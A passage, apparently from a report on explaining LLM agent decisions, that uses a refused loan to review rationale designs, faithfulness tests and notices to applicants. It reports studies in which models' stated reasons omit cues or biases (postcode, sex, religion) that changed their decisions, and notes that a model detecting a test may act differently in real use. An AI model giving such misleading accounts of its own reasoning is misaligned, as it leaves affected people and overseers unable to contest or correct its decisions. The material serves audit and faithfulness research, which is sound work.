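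The contradictions came from the way the researchers drew the actions. The prompt asked for an answer and then a reason, and the model wrote both. The researchers' software didn't use the written answer as the action. It took the probabilities of the leading tokens at the answer's position, added up those for each of the two actions, and rescaled the sums to give a probability of dismissal, P̂. It then adjusted this probability for a temperature of 0.7,

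P_T = σ(logit(P̂)/0.7), with logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) and σ its inverse,

and drew the action with its own random number. If P̂ is 0.60, the adjusted probability is 0.64. When the model's text argues for dismissal, the software will still draw escalation 36% of the time.

The software discarded every rationale that contradicted the action. In 11.0% of decisions in the visible arm, it had the model write a new rationale to fit the action, which Magistrali and Shani call a post hoc justification. In another 16.2%, it left the rationale empty. The remaining 73% or so kept their original rationale.

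This procedure was reasonable for the study, which needed an exact probability for every decision, and the 27.2% doesn't measure how often agents generally act against their own reasons. But a lender could easily build the same fault into its system if it ran the agent five times on each file, followed the majority and sent the letter from the first run. If each run has a 70% chance of refusing, the first letter will contain reasons for approval in about 23% of the cases that the majority refuses. If the software then requests a new letter, that letter will look flawless, but its text will have played no part in the decision. It is safer to take the decision and the reasons from the same piece of text, or to state in the letter that the decision was made by a vote.

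### A second model that writes the reasons

A second model can read the trace and write the reasons, so that the applicant does not receive the deciding model's justification of its own decision. Using a separate system to write rationales predates today's agents. AIwire (2019) reported on university researchers who collected human explanations, trained a system to generate similar rationales for an AI agent, and asked people which ones they preferred. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection applies to such systems, because nothing ensures that the generated text reflects how the agent reached its decision.

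Software by Vineis and colleagues bases the explanation on the agent's trace. It first divides the agent's goal into requirements, which for the loan might include establishing the applicant's debts and length of employment. At each step, a language model notes which requirements the agent treated as settled and what evidence there was, with a pointer to the relevant place in the trace. Ordinary code rejects notes without a valid pointer. A model then writes the explanation from the resulting report.

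The report can show where the agent acted without supporting evidence. For example, it marks a mismatch if the agent proceeded as though it had verified the applicant's employment but the trace contains no evidence about it. Human and automated judges found explanations based on these reports more faithful and more complete than those from a model simply asked to explain the trace. But the report also accepts the agent's own notes as evidence, under the label "self grounded", so an agent that wrote "employment: 14 months" without looking it up could pass. A lender should require evidence from a tool or a document.

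Vineis and colleagues designed the method for use after a run. A lender could make it the last stage of the run and send the letter only after the second model has finished. This adds roughly one model call per step and one for the final text.

"Faithful" here means faithful to the trace. The second model can report that the agent found a debt of €18,000 and then refused, but it can't tell any better than another reader how the two are linked. Its typical error is to write a letter that gets every fact in the trace right but adds a causal link of its own. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) notes a similar limit in systems that turn SHAP values into prose. Researchers check the prose against the values and assume that the values are faithful to the model.

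### Reasons from a fixed list

The lender can make the connection between reasons and decision certain by computing the decision from the reasons. *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (Hölter, Geis and colleagues, 2026) does this for medical bills. Ordinary software checks everything that needs no reading, such as whether a doctor billed for a treatment too many times. For each item on the bill, a language model decides whether the medical notes support it, contradict it or lack required information. A verdict of support or contradiction counts only if the model supplies a passage that appears word for word in the notes. A fixed rule then takes the most serious finding as the outcome.

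For the loan, the model would judge each criterion separately and quote the file:

| Criterion | Model's finding | Passage from the file |
|---|---|---|
| Debt within the limit | Not met | "Outstanding balance: €18,000" |
| At least 12 months in current job | Met | "Employed since September 2025" |
| No missed payments | Met | "No arrears recorded" |

The rule would be to refuse if any criterion is not met, to refer the file to a loan officer if information is missing, and to approve otherwise. The debt would then be the reason for this refusal, because the rule would have led to approval if the first finding had been "met".

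Hölter and colleagues tested the design on 36 constructed cases with four open models. The design took 79 model calls, compared with 36 when a model judged each case in one go. Accuracy didn't consistently improve. One model got 28 cases right with the design and 35 without it, while another improved from 19 to 22 and wrongly accepted 5 bills instead of 14. The word-for-word requirement also turned some correct verdicts into "incomplete" because the model hadn't quoted accurately. Each model worked through the cases only once, so the test doesn't show how much the findings vary between runs.

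The rule explains how the findings led to the decision, but not how the model reached the findings from the file. A postcode could still lead the model to read an ambiguous payslip unfavourably. The quotation proves that the passage exists, but a reader has to judge whether it supports the finding. A fixed list of criteria can also lack the real reason. If the word "temporary" on an old payslip counts against the applicant and no criterion covers it, the model may give a worse finding on job history instead. Regulation B forbids lenders from doing the same on a form by ticking the closest listed reason in place of the real one.

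When a rule computes the decision, it is easy to list every reason that was sufficient for refusal. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) shows why a full list is useful. If an applicant fails on both debt and job history, a letter that names only debt is true, but paying off the debt won't lead to approval. The paper recommends building such explanations from the rule that makes the decision, and judging them by whether acting on them leads to approval.

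Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning*, use a language model to write readable decision rules as a program. Statistical tests remove the weak rules, and the program then decides every case without calling the model again. The same data always produce the same decision and the same reasons. But the program needs structured data, so it can't assess an unusual payslip. A lender that adopts it also no longer has an agent making the decision.

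### Several models and their disagreements

Bandara, Hewa and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Responsible and Explainable AI Agents with Consensus-Driven Reasoning*, object to letting the model that made a decision also justify it. In their design, several different models receive the same prompt and information and answer independently. The software keeps every answer word for word. A separate reasoning model then compares the answers, removes unsupported claims and produces the final decision. In their example, three models answer and a fourth combines the results.

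The lender might store an approval, a refusal that cites debt and a refusal that cites job history, followed by a final refusal that cites debt. A loan officer who reads all four can see that the case was close, which no single letter would show. Bandara and colleagues claim that explainability "emerges naturally" from such differences. They applied the design to podcasts, dental images and psychiatric diagnosis, among other tasks, and report better transparency and robustness.

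The differences between the three models' answers reveal uncertainty, but they don't explain the final decision, which the fourth model makes. Its preference for the two refusals over the approval needs explaining too. It may also discard the approval as an outlier, and the letter will then omit the most useful information, which will stay hidden unless the lender discloses the stored answers. The three models' answers could also differ only by chance, since each model answers once and one model's answers to the loan file already varied between runs.

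Agreement between models can also mislead. In the gambling experiment by Ge and colleagues, the correlation between the choices of any two leading reasoning models was above 0.8. Three such models could make the same mistake about an applicant, and their agreement would appear to confirm it.

### The Minimal Explanation Packet

Whichever design the lender chooses, it has to store the result with the evidence. Raza and colleagues propose a standard record for this, the Minimal Explanation Packet, which the software assembles from the trace before releasing the decision. Here is a packet for the refused loan, with invented entries.

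| Field | Content | Entry for the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Run ID | Identifies the run | Loan agent, 12 November 2026, run 417 |
| Decision summary | The question and the answer | Grant the loan? Refused |
| Plan graph | Steps, their links and rejected options | Credit record, then total debts, then employment. Rejected: ask for more bank statements |
| Tool inputs and outputs | Each call with its result and any error | Credit search: debt of €18,000. Employment check: 14 months. No errors |
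| Evidence hashes | Fingerprints of the inputs and the trace | One hash for the file, one for the trace |
| Policy and fairness deltas | Guardrails that the run set off, and measured disparities | No guardrail. Gap in refusal rates between men and women: 0.02 |
| Resource consumption | Energy, emissions and computing steps | 0.003 kWh, 1 g of CO₂, 5 steps |
| Signatures | Digital signatures of the agent and the operator | Agent's key, lender's key |
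| Timestamps | Start and end | 10:02:11 to 10:03:05 |

A gate then checks the signatures and hashes, whether the agent's steps matched its plan closely enough, and whether the measured disparity is below a limit before the refusal can go out. If any check fails, the software flags the decision, notifies a person and reverses the action. If an agent planned an employment check but skipped it, its decision could fail the gate before the applicant received a letter.

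The example packet has no field for the reasons. It would record that the agent found the debt and refused the loan, but not how the two are connected. The lender should add a separate field for the rationale, along with the model version and sampling settings, which the example also omits. A single run can't show a disparity between groups, so the 0.02 in the fairness field has to come from tests on many applicants, and it doesn't show whether this applicant's sex played a part.

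Raza and colleagues suggest a simple score for faithfulness,

A_f = |D_cite ∩ D_ret| / max{1, |D_cite|},

where D_cite is the set of sources that the output cites and D_ret the set that the agent retrieved. A letter that cites the credit record and the payslip scores 1 if the agent opened both. If it also cites a bank statement that the agent never opened, it scores 2/3. The score catches invented evidence, but a letter about debt would score 1 even if the postcode had led to the refusal. The packet is a proposal from a survey of the field, and its designers haven't yet tested it in a working system.

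### What an immediate rationale secures

Companies and researchers make large claims for explanations produced with the decision. DecisionRules, which sells decision software, advertises a structured explanation of every decision, "generated at the moment it was made," as a way to justify decisions to regulators. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a record for each decision that lists the policy clauses behind it, so that an auditor can find out why the system made it. Such a record explains a decision completely only where software applies a fixed limit, as with the blocked $40 refund.

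A rationale recorded with the decision is useful mainly because the lender can't adapt it to a later dispute. It offers little more insight than one the model produces afterwards, provided the lender keeps the trace and the same model version. Suppose the applicant proves that the €18,000 debt was repaid before the application. A lender without a stored reason could reply that the short job history would have led to a refusal anyway, and could find runs that seem to support this. A lender that recorded "existing debt" on the day of the refusal can't credibly switch to job history. Even a false rationale is useful, because it commits the lender to a claim that others can test.

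This protection depends on how the lender stores the statement. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents that sign each action with a private key and enter it in a tamper-evident record. In *TRACE* (2026), every claim that leads to an action gets its own record, and a revision adds a new record without deleting the old one. If a loan officer edits the agent's letter, the lender should likewise keep both versions. The lender should also seal the first rationale the agent writes, because otherwise the lender could generate ten and sign the most convenient one.

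A vague rationale gives no such protection, because a phrase like "overall risk profile" would fit any later argument. A specific reason, such as "existing debt of €18,000", can be shown to be wrong. Specific reasons also become more useful as they accumulate. After a year, an auditor could check whether the applicants the agent refused because of debt owed more than those it approved.

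## Testing whether a rationale reflects what drove the decision

The agent's stored rationale gives existing debt of €18,000 as the reason for the refusal. Researchers test whether rationales like this one are faithful by changing something in the case or in the chain of thought and checking what happens to the decision.

| Test | What the tester changes | Sign of an unfaithful rationale |
|---|---|---|
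| Cue test | Adds something to the file that should not matter | The decision changes and the rationale doesn't mention the addition |
| Truncation test | Shortens, corrupts or replaces the chain of thought | The decision stays the same |
| Changed-reason test | Alters the file so that the stated reason no longer holds | The decision stays the same |

Each test needs many cases. The results indicate how much to trust an agent's rationales in general, but they can't prove that the reason in one applicant's letter is true.

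### Adding a cue

The lender tests whether postcodes influence its agent by running the agent on a set of files, and again on copies in which only the postcode differs. Where the decision changed, the lender reads the rationale for the altered copy. The faithfulness rate is the share of these rationales that mention the postcode as a reason.

A 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues made the method well known. According to the forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the researchers built sets of similar questions that differed in one biasing feature. The feature affected the models' answers, but no chain of thought mentioned it.

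In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They added six kinds of cue to multiple-choice questions. When a cue changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, as Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*. Training that rewarded correct answers improved this only modestly.

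Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a cue and once with each of six cues, all of which pointed to the same wrong answer. The cues included a claim that a Stanford professor favoured that answer and a claim that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Young counted a cue as influential only if the model switched to the suggested answer, which happened 10,276 times. Young then used Claude Sonnet 4 to assess whether each chain of thought had relied on the cue.

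The models disclosed the cue in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They disclosed the supposed earlier answer least often (35.5%) and an answer key obtained without authorisation most often (79.4%). Larger models were not consistently more faithful.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this test, almost double its result in Anthropic's. Young's cues were more explicit, the judge applied a broader definition of disclosure, and the supplier may have updated the model. The choice of judge can also change the score for the same texts. Qwen3.5-27B's score rose from 68.3% to 98.9% under a second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other models. A supplier that advertises a faithfulness rate should therefore also state the cues and judge used to measure it.

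An applicant usually receives a letter, not the chain of thought. Young found words connected with the cue in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93% and 0%. The data don't establish Young's suggestion that models systematically suppress what they have recognised, because the prompt asked the models to select an answer, not to justify it. Still, a lender that tests only the chain of thought will learn little about its letters.

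In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) ran a cue test on loan decisions. A language model suggested factors that might influence a lender, then wrote paired versions of up to 2,500 synthetic applications, one with a given factor and one without. Seven models approved or rejected each version. The researchers reported a factor as a hidden influence if it shifted decisions significantly in one direction and the models cited it in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decisions differed.

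Five of the seven models favoured women, with no mention of this in their output. Gemma 3 27B approved applicants with good English 4.8 percentage points more often, and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured minority religions by 3.7 points. In one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, Claude's reasoning treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. A rejection letter citing debt would have looked reasonable.

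A rationale can also mention a factor without giving it as a reason for the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned an applicant's background and dismissed it, in one case as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Arcuschin and colleagues counted such dismissals as mentions, which makes sense when looking for factors that are never mentioned. A lender should count them separately, because a factor the model dismisses may still affect its decision.

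### Shortening or corrupting the chain of thought

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought off after each sentence and had the model answer immediately. If the answer stopped changing early in the text, it was probably fixed before the model wrote the rest. They also inserted mistakes into the reasoning to see whether the answer changed. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied considerably by task.

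In the loan case, the lender would stop the agent after each sentence and make it decide at once. If it refuses in 95% of attempts after its first sentence and 96% after its last, the later sentences about debt did almost nothing to produce the refusal. This differs from resuming a run, where the agent can keep reasoning and looking things up.

Such a result doesn't prove that the debt was irrelevant. Lanham and colleagues warn that reasoning written after the conclusion can be faithful, and that reasoning written before it can be unfaithful. The measure may also partly reflect the model's ability, as the title of *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* suggests. If a model can answer an easy question without written reasoning, deleting that reasoning won't change its answer.

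The truncation test and the cue test can give conflicting results for the same text. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran a cue test on three small models and found that at least 80% of the chains of thought did not mention an influential cue. They then replaced each chain of thought that omitted the cue with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one it changed 60%. The text had helped to produce those answers even though it omitted the cue.

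### Changing the stated reason

In the changed-reason test, if the agent cites debt, the lender lowers the debt in the file and checks whether the agent now approves the loan. This test comes closest to what an applicant will do with the letter, and it resembles the counterfactual explanation that the Court of Justice suggested in CK's case.

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) applied this test to systems that match patients with clinical trials. When a system rejected a patient, a language model rewrote the patient's record so that the stated reasons for the rejection no longer held. Another model discarded faulty edits, and the system then evaluated the edited record.

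| System and model | Rejections that became acceptances |
|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompt, GPT-4.1 | 65.0% |
| TrialGPT, GPT-4.1 | 61.1% |
| Chain-of-thought prompt, GPT-5 | 59.5% |
| Direct prompt that asks for the changes needed, GPT-4.1 | 57.7% |
| Direct prompt, GPT-4.1 | 48.9% |
| Zero-shot matcher, GPT-4.1 | 26.6% |

A clinician checked a sample of the edits and found about 80% valid, so the true rates may be higher. If every invalid edit had left the rejection in place, the best result would rise from 65% to about 81%, and the worst from 27% to 33%. Even then, many patients who had dealt with every stated obstacle would still be rejected.

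The researchers' own system avoids this gap by using a logic solver to compute the decision and the conditions that would reverse it, much as a fixed rule can compute a loan decision from a list of findings. Neither method guarantees that the language model read the record correctly.

If changing the debt doesn't change the decision, the stated reason may still be true, because a short job history may also have been sufficient for refusal. The lender can distinguish an incomplete reason from a false one by also changing the job history. If neither change alone has an effect but both together lead to approval, the debt mattered and the letter left out the job history.

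The edited file must also be believable, because a model may react to a contradiction created by the edit rather than to the change being tested. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes altered medical cases in which the patient's age no longer matched their menopausal status.

Developers can use the test to improve a system as well as to judge it. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), a study of alerts about possible money laundering, researchers measured faithfulness by removing evidence the system had cited. A version that only retrieved evidence scored 0.57, while the full method, which includes counterfactual checks, scored 0.76.

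### Unfaithful reasoning without a planted cue

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* observes that leading models increasingly resist planted cues, but a model that does so can still respond to something nobody thought to plant. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. They asked 15 leading models and a base model 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", ten times each. A model that consistently answers no to both must be wrong about one.

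Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, answered no when asked whether a river in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina, on the grounds that India is in the northern hemisphere. When the researchers swapped the places, it usually answered no again, this time on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Under the study's strict criteria, the share of question pairs with unfaithful answers ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini. The different wording may have led the models to recall different facts, though the researchers found signs that the bias towards one answer was present before the reasoning began.

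A lender could adapt this by asking its agent in some runs whether to approve an application and in others whether to refuse it. If the agent tends to answer no to both, citing debt as the reason not to approve and steady income as the reason not to refuse, the wording of the question is influencing the decision.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated the search for causes that nobody had planted. Their software samples 30 responses to a prompt, flags an unexpected behaviour, and edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find what causes that behaviour. In one case, Qwen3-8B had to choose two television shows from a list of 14. It always included *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and its chain of thought cited the show's success. When the software moved the show to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

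An agent may likewise give more weight to whichever debt the credit search lists first. A lender could look for such effects in a sample of refusals, at roughly $1 to $2 per investigation. Reading the model's internal activity would not replace these experiments. Karvonen and colleagues gave a predictor three tools for reading that activity, including natural language autoencoders, and none improved its predictions of which edits would change the model's behaviour.

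### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that chains of thought are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They object that researchers often assume otherwise, and estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also treated them as a way to make models interpretable, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI. The cue tests support the claim that a chain of thought isn't sufficient, because models left out cues that had changed their answers, but the tests don't show that chains of thought are uninformative.

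METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) agrees that one can't take everything in a chain of thought at face value, but examines whether it contains enough information to monitor a model. METR compares the text to a scratchpad that helps a model remember and plan. If a model can't solve a task without writing down intermediate steps, those steps have to appear in the text, where a reader can find them. METR's experiments suggest that this may be enough for monitoring.

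How far this helps the lender depends on the step. An agent that has to add up 17 debts in different currencies may need to write out the calculation, so an error in it is likely to be visible. But the agent does not need to write out any reasoning to decide that the total is "too high", which is the statement that ends up in the letter. Arcuschin and colleagues point out in their study of loans that even a necessary chain of thought can omit something that influenced the result.

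Zaman and Srivastava defend chains of thought on different grounds. They argue that a text which leaves out a cue may be incomplete without being unfaithful, since any short account of a model's calculations has to leave things out. To support this, they measured whether a cue can act through a text that doesn't mention it. In the loan case, the measure would be

indirect effect = P(refuse | x, c′) − P(refuse | x, c),

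where x is the original file, c the chain of thought the agent wrote about it, and c′ the one it wrote when the file contained the cue. If pasting c′ into a run on the original file makes refusal more likely, the text carries some of the cue's influence. For the professor cue, they found a positive indirect effect in all three small models on every task.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses would mention the cue. For one model and the professor cue, the chance approached 90% with 16 responses. It barely rose for some other cues. They take the increase as a sign that single responses are often just incomplete. However, a model that mentioned the cue in only 13% of responses would also reach 89% with 16 independent attempts (1 − 0.87¹⁶). An applicant receives only one letter, so the relevant figure is the chance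 that a single response mentions the cue.

The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful text is useful for understanding models, but it does little to help an applicant. If the postcode made the agent describe an ordinary debt as alarming, the sentence about debt helped cause the refusal, but the letter would still omit the postcode's influence. It would probably breach a duty to state the factors actually considered.

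*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) proposes a general standard of evidence for crediting a system with explaining decisions. The paper concerns language models that explain human decisions, but its argument also applies to models that explain their own. Wang distinguishes between predicting a decision, writing a plausible rationale for it, and explaining it. A system can predict decisions accurately and give convincing reasons for them without having identified what produced them. Before crediting a system with an explanation, researchers should specify what the explanation is supposed to track, such as sensitivity to losses. They should then find evidence that could not also have come from a system that only writes plausible rationales, and limit the credit to the kinds of decision they tested.

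The lender can get a second rationale for comparison by giving another model the applicant's file and the word "refused" and asking it for reasons. It then compares how well the two rationales predict the effect of lowering the debt or lengthening the job history on the agent's decision. If they predict it equally well, the test gives no evidence that the agent's rationale reflects what drove the decision, because a model could have guessed as much from the file and the outcome.

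Evidence on whether models' own explanations pass this kind of test is mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that they help to predict a model's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues found no such benefit for two models without special training, regardless of which of five other models read the explanations. They suggest that the tasks may explain the difference, because the favourable result came from classifying structured data, while theirs came from odd behaviour in open-ended conversations. A loan application resembles the structured data, which is some reason for optimism, but an agent that searches for documents is less predictable than a classifier.

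### How chance distorts the tests

A decision that changes after someone adds a cue may have changed by chance. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, criticise faithfulness tests for treating single runs as definitive. The lender can correct for this by also rerunning the files without the cue.

Suppose it does so with 200 applications. All the figures are invented.

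| Second run compared with the first | Number of applications |
|---|---|
| Decision changes on a plain rerun | 24 |
| Decision changes with a postcode cue | 64 |
| Decision changes with the cue, and the rationale mentions the cue | 16 |

Without the plain rerun, the lender would conclude that 48 of 64 rationales (75%) concealed the cue's influence. But about 24 of those decisions would have changed anyway, and their rationales had no influence to disclose. That leaves about 40 changes due to the cue. Even if all 16 mentions belong to these 40, at least 24 changes (60%) went undisclosed. In general,

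undisclosed changes ≥ (C − B) − M,

where C is the number of changes with the cue, B the number on a plain rerun, and M the number of changed decisions whose rationales mention the cue.

The calculation assumes that chance changes stay at 24 when the lender adds the cue. They may not, because language models can react to edits as trivial as a deleted comma, an example given by Herrewijnen and colleagues. A better baseline is therefore a rerun with a harmless edit of the same size, such as a different application number. The counts also have sampling error. A rough 95% interval for the changes due to the cue runs from 24 to 56. At the lower end, only 8 would be certain to be undisclosed.

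Random variation in an agent's decisions makes a rationale look worse in the cue test but better in the other two. Halving the debt in the invented loan file raised approvals from 30% to 85%, but a tester who ran only the altered file would attribute 85 percentage points to the change instead of 55. The flip rates for clinical trials aren't corrected for this kind of baseline, so some of those reversals may also have happened by chance. In a truncation test, a decision that changes by chance can look as though it depended on the missing text.

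The published cue tests deal with chance in different ways. Young set the temperature to zero and counted only switches to the suggested answer, which excludes many chance changes but not all. In the loan study, Arcuschin and colleagues compared the number of changes in each direction, since chance should produce about as many one way as the other. For the 3.7-point religion effect, their figures imply that decisions differed in roughly 350 of 2,500 pairs, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against. The difference of about 90 is good evidence that religion influenced the decisions. But the 12.4% rate at which Claude cited religion is calculated over all 350 pairs, which gives about 43 mentions. Even if all of these mentions belonged to the net 90 changes, about half of those changes went undisclosed. The influence was therefore still often undisclosed, but the concealment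 could be much less severe than 12.4% suggests.

Larger samples also help rule out chance results. The researchers who studied pairs of opposite questions collected many more responses from eight models with low rates of unfaithfulness. On average, 76% of the pairs they had called unfaithful still met their criteria. The rest had probably met them by chance.

### An acceptance procedure for the lender

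Before using the agent, the lender can require it to pass a fixed set of tests. The number of files needed depends on the smallest influence the lender wants to detect. If 12% of decisions change on a rerun, about 220 files give an 80% chance of detecting a cue that changes another 10% of decisions. For a cue that changes another 5%, the same chance of detection requires about 780 files. The limits below are examples, since no law or standard prescribes them.

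| Version of the 780 files | The agent fails if |
|---|---|
| Harmless edit, as the baseline | More than 15% of decisions change |
| Forbidden factor added, such as a postcode | Significantly more decisions change than in the baseline |
| Permitted factor added, such as a gap in employment | Rationales disclose fewer than 90% of the additional changes |
| Stated reason removed, for refused files | Approvals rise by less than 50 points above the baseline |
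| An item the rationale didn't cite changed, for refused files | Approvals rise by more than 10 points above the baseline |

Disclosing a forbidden factor doesn't excuse using it, because an agent that openly refuses people over their postcode is still discriminating. For permitted factors, the lender should cautiously assume that as many mentions as possible come from chance changes. If there are 64 changes and 24 are expected by chance, it would need 60 mentions to be sure that the rationales disclosed the factor in at least 36 of the 40 additional changes.

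The lender should write down the files, the cues, the limits and the method of judging rationales before the first run. Otherwise it could choose a lenient judge after seeing the results. People should also check a sample of the judge's verdicts. Zaman and Srivastava found that their judge model detected only 31% of the mentions that people identified.

A model that detects a test may behave differently in real use, so the lender should also remove the stated reason from a random sample of real refusals every month. It should repeat the whole procedure whenever the supplier updates the model or the lender changes its lending rules or the form of the rationale. Results from an earlier version are a poor guide, since two DeepSeek models differed by 15 points in Young's test. At 23 cents a run, six runs on each of 780 files would cost about $1,100.

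## Giving the explanation to the affected person and the human reviewer

Once the lender has tested a rationale, the applicant may need it to decide whether to accept the refusal, correct something or contest it. A loan officer reviewing the case may also need it to decide whether the agent's decision was wrong. One text rarely suits both readers, because the applicant knows which debts they have repaid, while the officer knows the lending rules and can open the trace.

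### What the applicant needs

ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, distinguishes six types of explanation. Each can describe the process (how the organisation designed and runs its system) or the outcome (what happened in one decision). For the loan, the six types might look like this.

| Type | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | How the lender obtains and tests the agent's reasons | A debt of €18,000 led to the refusal |
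| Responsibility | Who built the agent and who answers for it | Whom to ask for a human review, and how long it takes |
| Data | How the developers chose and checked the data for training and testing | The debt figure came from a credit bureau |
| Fairness | How the lender tests for bias | How the agent treated similar applicants |
| Safety and performance | How accurate and reliable the agent is in general | The agent approved this file in 6 of 20 further runs |
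| Impact | Which effects on applicants the lender considered | What the refusal means for the applicant, and what might change it |

The ICO doesn't expect every applicant to receive all six types of explanation. A refused applicant mainly needs the outcome column, and the lender can put most of the process column on its website because it is the same for everyone. The guidance is written for conventional models and doesn't discuss variation between runs. However, the ICO does ask organisations to show how uncertain a result is, for example with error bars, which is the best reason to put the six approvals under safety and performance.

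Notices now matter more in the UK because the law allows more fully automated decisions. On 5 February 2026, a permissive framework with safeguards replaced the general prohibition on such decisions (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). Inside Privacy quotes the regulator describing the new rules as "a right of challenge with safeguards", but applicants can't make much use of that right if they don't know what to challenge.

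### A bad notice and a good one

Here is a bad notice for the invented case:

> Thank you for your application. Our AI system assessed your income, debts, employment and other factors. We cannot currently offer you a loan because of your overall risk profile. Reducing your financial commitments may improve your chances in future.

The lender could send this to anyone it refuses. The applicant can't check any of it and doesn't learn where the information came from or how to object.

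A better notice assumes that the lender has read the trace and tested the stated reason:

> We refused your loan application on 12 November 2026. An AI system made the decision, and no employee reviewed it first. The main reason was an existing debt of €18,000. This figure came from a credit bureau, not from your application form. If it is wrong, you can send us proof, and we will correct it and decide again. The system also read your application form and payslips, but it had no information about your savings. Please tell us about anything important that it missed. Our system does not always reach the same decision on the same information. In 20 further runs, it refused 14 times and approved 6 times. In some refusals, it cited your 14 months in your current job. When we halved the debt figure, it approved 17 times out of 20. You can ask a loan officer, who can approve the loan, to decide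 your application afresh. If you reply to this letter by 12 December, we will answer within 14 days.

An applicant can compare the €18,000 with their own records in a few minutes. The figures for half the debt indicate how much repayment might help, but they don't guarantee approval. Depending on the country, the law may require the explanation to include more.

### More explanation, fewer challenges

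The sentence about savings is there because of an experiment on credit decisions. In *Credit where credit is due*, a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 adults to imagine themselves as five different applicants. The participants saw each applicant's profile, an algorithm's decision and one of four kinds of explanation. They then accepted or challenged the decision, and earned money for correct answers. In three of the five cases, the algorithm had wrongly refused the applicant.

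| Explanation | Challenged a refusal based on false data | Challenged a refusal based on one factor alone | Challenged a refusal that ignored a high income | Felt confident about challenging errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the data available to the algorithm | 92% | 77% | 51% | 72% |
| Only the factors it used, with their importance | 94% | 71% | 40% | 78% |
| The factors it used, with importance, sources and averages | 95% | 71% | 36% | 76% |
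| The same, plus the exact decision rule | 93% | 59% | 31% | 76% |

People who learned more about the algorithm's logic felt more confident but challenged fewer of the refusals caused by faults in that logic. The exact rule did the most harm, although it was completely faithful. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the rule checked whether the algorithm had followed it and stopped asking whether the rule was sensible. In one case, the algorithm had refused someone with an income of £280,000 without considering their income. The list of all available data may have made this omission easier to notice.

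Every group received some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether explaining is worse than not explaining. The researchers also counted a decision as mistaken if it differed from their own prediction of missed payments, which real applicants could dispute. Still, the result is a problem for a lender that computes decisions from a fixed list of criteria. It can state its rule exactly, but it should also list the information the rule leaves out.

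### Should the lender admit that another run might have approved the loan?

An applicant who learns about the six approvals knows that the decision was close, which is a good reason to ask for a human review. Without that information, most people would assume the system would refuse them again. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that people were less likely to accept a wrong answer if the explanation contradicted itself. One answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. This is only indirect evidence about disclosing variation, because the contradictions were within single answers and the researchers hadn't assigned them at random. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People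 Attribute* (2025) cites earlier studies in which conveying uncertainty reduced people's reliance on AI.

Disclosure also has drawbacks. If the agent approves 30% of the time, someone who applies three times has a 66% chance of at least one approval (1 − 0.7³), so disclosure could encourage people to keep applying. Some applicants will feel that the lender decided by chance. The figures are also imprecise with only 20 runs, and extra numbers may distract from an error in the recorded debt.

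On balance, a lender that has found disagreement between runs should tell the applicant in one or two sentences. Applicants may then try again in the hope of a different result, but the lender can prevent this by keeping its decision until something in the file changes. They may also feel that the decision was made by chance. This is partly accurate, which is a reason to change the system rather than conceal the disagreement. The lender should be more careful about telling an applicant that all 20 runs ended in refusal. If every run used the same false debt, their agreement would not show that the refusal was correct, and mentioning it might discourage a justified complaint.

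### What Article 14 asks of human oversight

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 14* contains the rules on human oversight of high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand a system's capacities and limitations, notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26(2) requires deployers to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For credit systems, both articles apply from December 2027.

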